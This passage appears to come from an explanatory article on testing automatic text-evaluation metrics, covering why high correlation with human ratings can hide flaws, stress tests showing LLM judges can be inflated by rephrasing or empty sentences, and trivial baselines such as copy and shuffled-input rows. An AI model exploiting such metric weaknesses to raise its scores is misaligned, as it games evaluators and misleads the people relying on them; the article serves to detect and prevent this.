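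**Combining metrics** helps only if their weaknesses differ. Chen and Eger's combination worked because entailment models and COMET make different mistakes. Adding metrics can also dilute the best ones. In *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, nine estimators scored professional translations in 41,412 directions. The best one averaged 0.623 out of 1, while the mean of all nine was 0.463. The test contained only good translations, so it doesn't show whether the nine-estimator average would be better than the best estimator at rejecting bad ones.

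### Why high correlations gave no warning

Many of these metrics had already passed the usual test, correlation with human judgments. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reports that developers first validate most metrics this way on one task, and that later studies often find inconsistent results or no correlation.

A high correlation can hide a serious flaw even when the flaw occurs in the test data. Suppose a metric ranks 1,000 outputs exactly as people do, except that it puts the worst one first. That output is 999 places too high, and each of the others is one place too low, so the rank correlation is

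1 − 6 × (999² + 999 × 1²) / (1000 × (1000² − 1)) = 0.994

A program that searches for the highest score would return the worst of the thousand outputs, even though a researcher would be very pleased with this correlation.

The test data come from ordinary systems, so they seldom include degenerate outputs. SOME's high correlation, for example, applies to outputs that closely resemble the input and gives no information about outputs like "Thank you very much."

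Durmus and colleagues give an extreme example. If the replies in a dialogue study were all either professional writing or ungrammatical nonsense, a simple grammar checker's scores would closely match human ratings. They call a feature like grammar a spurious correlate if it predicts human ratings on one dataset but not on another carefully built to test it. The composition of the test set can even reverse which of two metrics looks better, as happened when Shen and colleagues added a few copies to their paraphrases.

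Testing an estimator only on good outputs is riskier still. The study of 41,412 translation directions treated high scores on professional translations as a sign of reliability, so a metric that gave every text the top score would have looked the most reliable. The researchers acknowledge that an estimator that scores good translations highly may not reject poor ones.

Correlation can also lead researchers to discard a useful metric. The better entailment model in Chen and Eger's experiment was the best at detecting changes of meaning, but it looks almost worthless when judged by correlation alone.

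### Tests that go beyond correlation

Goto and colleagues ask researchers to test reference-free metrics for resistance to exploits as well as correlation. Some recent work does something similar. *AutoMetrics* (2025) describes a test in which a language model devises ways to make outputs worse, and a good metric should give the worse outputs lower scores. A second test makes harmless changes, such as replacing words with synonyms, which should not change the scores. *Litmus* (2026) measures how far scores fall as the damage gets more severe and reports this alongside agreement on real outputs.

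*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) proposes using deliberately damaged texts instead of human ratings to compare metrics. The method counts as successful if it ranks the metrics as human ratings would. Replacing human ratings would save money, but if those ratings cover only ordinary outputs, a method that reproduces their ranking may well also fail to show which metrics reward degenerate outputs.

A test also has to include outputs that could raise the score, because a metric can penalize damaged text and still be exploitable. SOME would probably lower its score for a correction with jumbled words, but it would still score "The weather is mild." higher than the original correction.

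In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. In 37 tests they removed or corrupted information, which should have lowered the score. In 30 others they tried to raise the score without adding information, for example by rephrasing the text, appending empty sentences or making its claims more extreme. All the metrics in the table use references.

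| Metric | Correlation with human ratings (four datasets) | Failed to penalize damage (of 37) | Score raised without new information (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |
| Comparison of whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Comparison by statement | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

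The judges agreed best with people and were the easiest to manipulate. The statement-based metric breaks the reference into single claims and uses a language model to check whether the output supports each one. It then does the same with claims from an unrelated reference and subtracts the second result from the first. Generic text tends to support both sets about equally, so it scores low.

No single column is enough to choose a metric. The metric that compares whole texts resisted every manipulation but failed 15 of the 37 damage tests. Even a metric that returned random numbers would resist nearly every manipulation. The statement-based metric did well on both sets of tests, but people would still disagree with it more often than with the judges.

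Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may also be reasonable. Xu and colleagues allowed the rephrasing to reorganize a review, and readers may prefer a better-organized one. In another test, a language model wrote new answers to medical questions using only the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored these 1.18 standard deviations above the originals, although they should have contained less information. Some of the new answers may have been better.

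The judges usually caught the simplest degenerate output, a text written for a different task. When Xu and colleagues substituted such a text for the original, only GPT-4o-mini sometimes failed to lower the score. This fits the dialogue results, where GPT-4 rejected most stock replies but accepted some human replies with small flaws.

The choice of test items matters as much as the number of tests. Chen and Eger note that most recent metrics were right more than 95% of the time in another 2022 study, which compared a translation with a damaged version of itself. A metric can pass that test by measuring overlap. Chen and Eger's own test was much harder because the wrong translation stayed close to the original wording and the correct one did not.

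### Trivial baselines in every results table

Researchers can find many of these problems by adding a few trivial baselines to their results tables. A copy baseline takes one line of code and needs no human ratings, because it is already known not to have done the task. If it outscores a real system, the score is unsuitable for ranking systems on that task. Krishna and colleagues' table includes both a copy baseline and the mix, so readers can see that the geometric mean is unreliable.

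A fixed-sentence row requires more care, because a sentence chosen at random might score too low to be informative. Goto and colleagues had to search for theirs. An easier method would be to take the highest-scoring output from any system in the comparison and return it for every input.

Another useful row keeps a real system's outputs but assigns each one to the wrong input. Fluency stays exactly the same, so any fall in the average score comes from terms that depend on the input:

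fall = average score with the right inputs − average score with the wrong inputs

If a system always outputs the same sentence, shuffling the inputs doesn't change its average score at all, provided the shuffle uses each input once. On SOME, shuffling could hardly lower any system's score by more than 0.02, because meaning carries only 2% of the weight. This test would have shown the weakness without searching for a bad output. The statement-based metric of Xu and colleagues builds a similar subtraction into the score itself. The copy baseline is still necessary because shuffling doesn't reveal copying, since a copy matches its own input perfectly and the other inputs hardly at all.

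Researchers could test whether a metric detects changes of meaning by altering one name, number or weekday in each output of a good system, as Chen and Eger did with translations. If the altered outputs score almost as well as the originals, the similarity term has the same weakness that caused the Sunday sentence to rank first.

Durmus and colleagues recommend a comparable check on the metrics themselves, in which anyone proposing a new metric reports how well simple measures such as length, perplexity and word overlap predict the same human ratings. They suggest that each research community agree on a standard list of these measures.

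Researchers should also report results separately for each language or dataset, because an average can hide a failure such as the copy baseline's high rank in Amharic detoxification.

Fixed baselines can't cover everything a model will learn to do during training, so Xu and colleagues suggest tests in which a program searches for new ways to raise the score without adding information.
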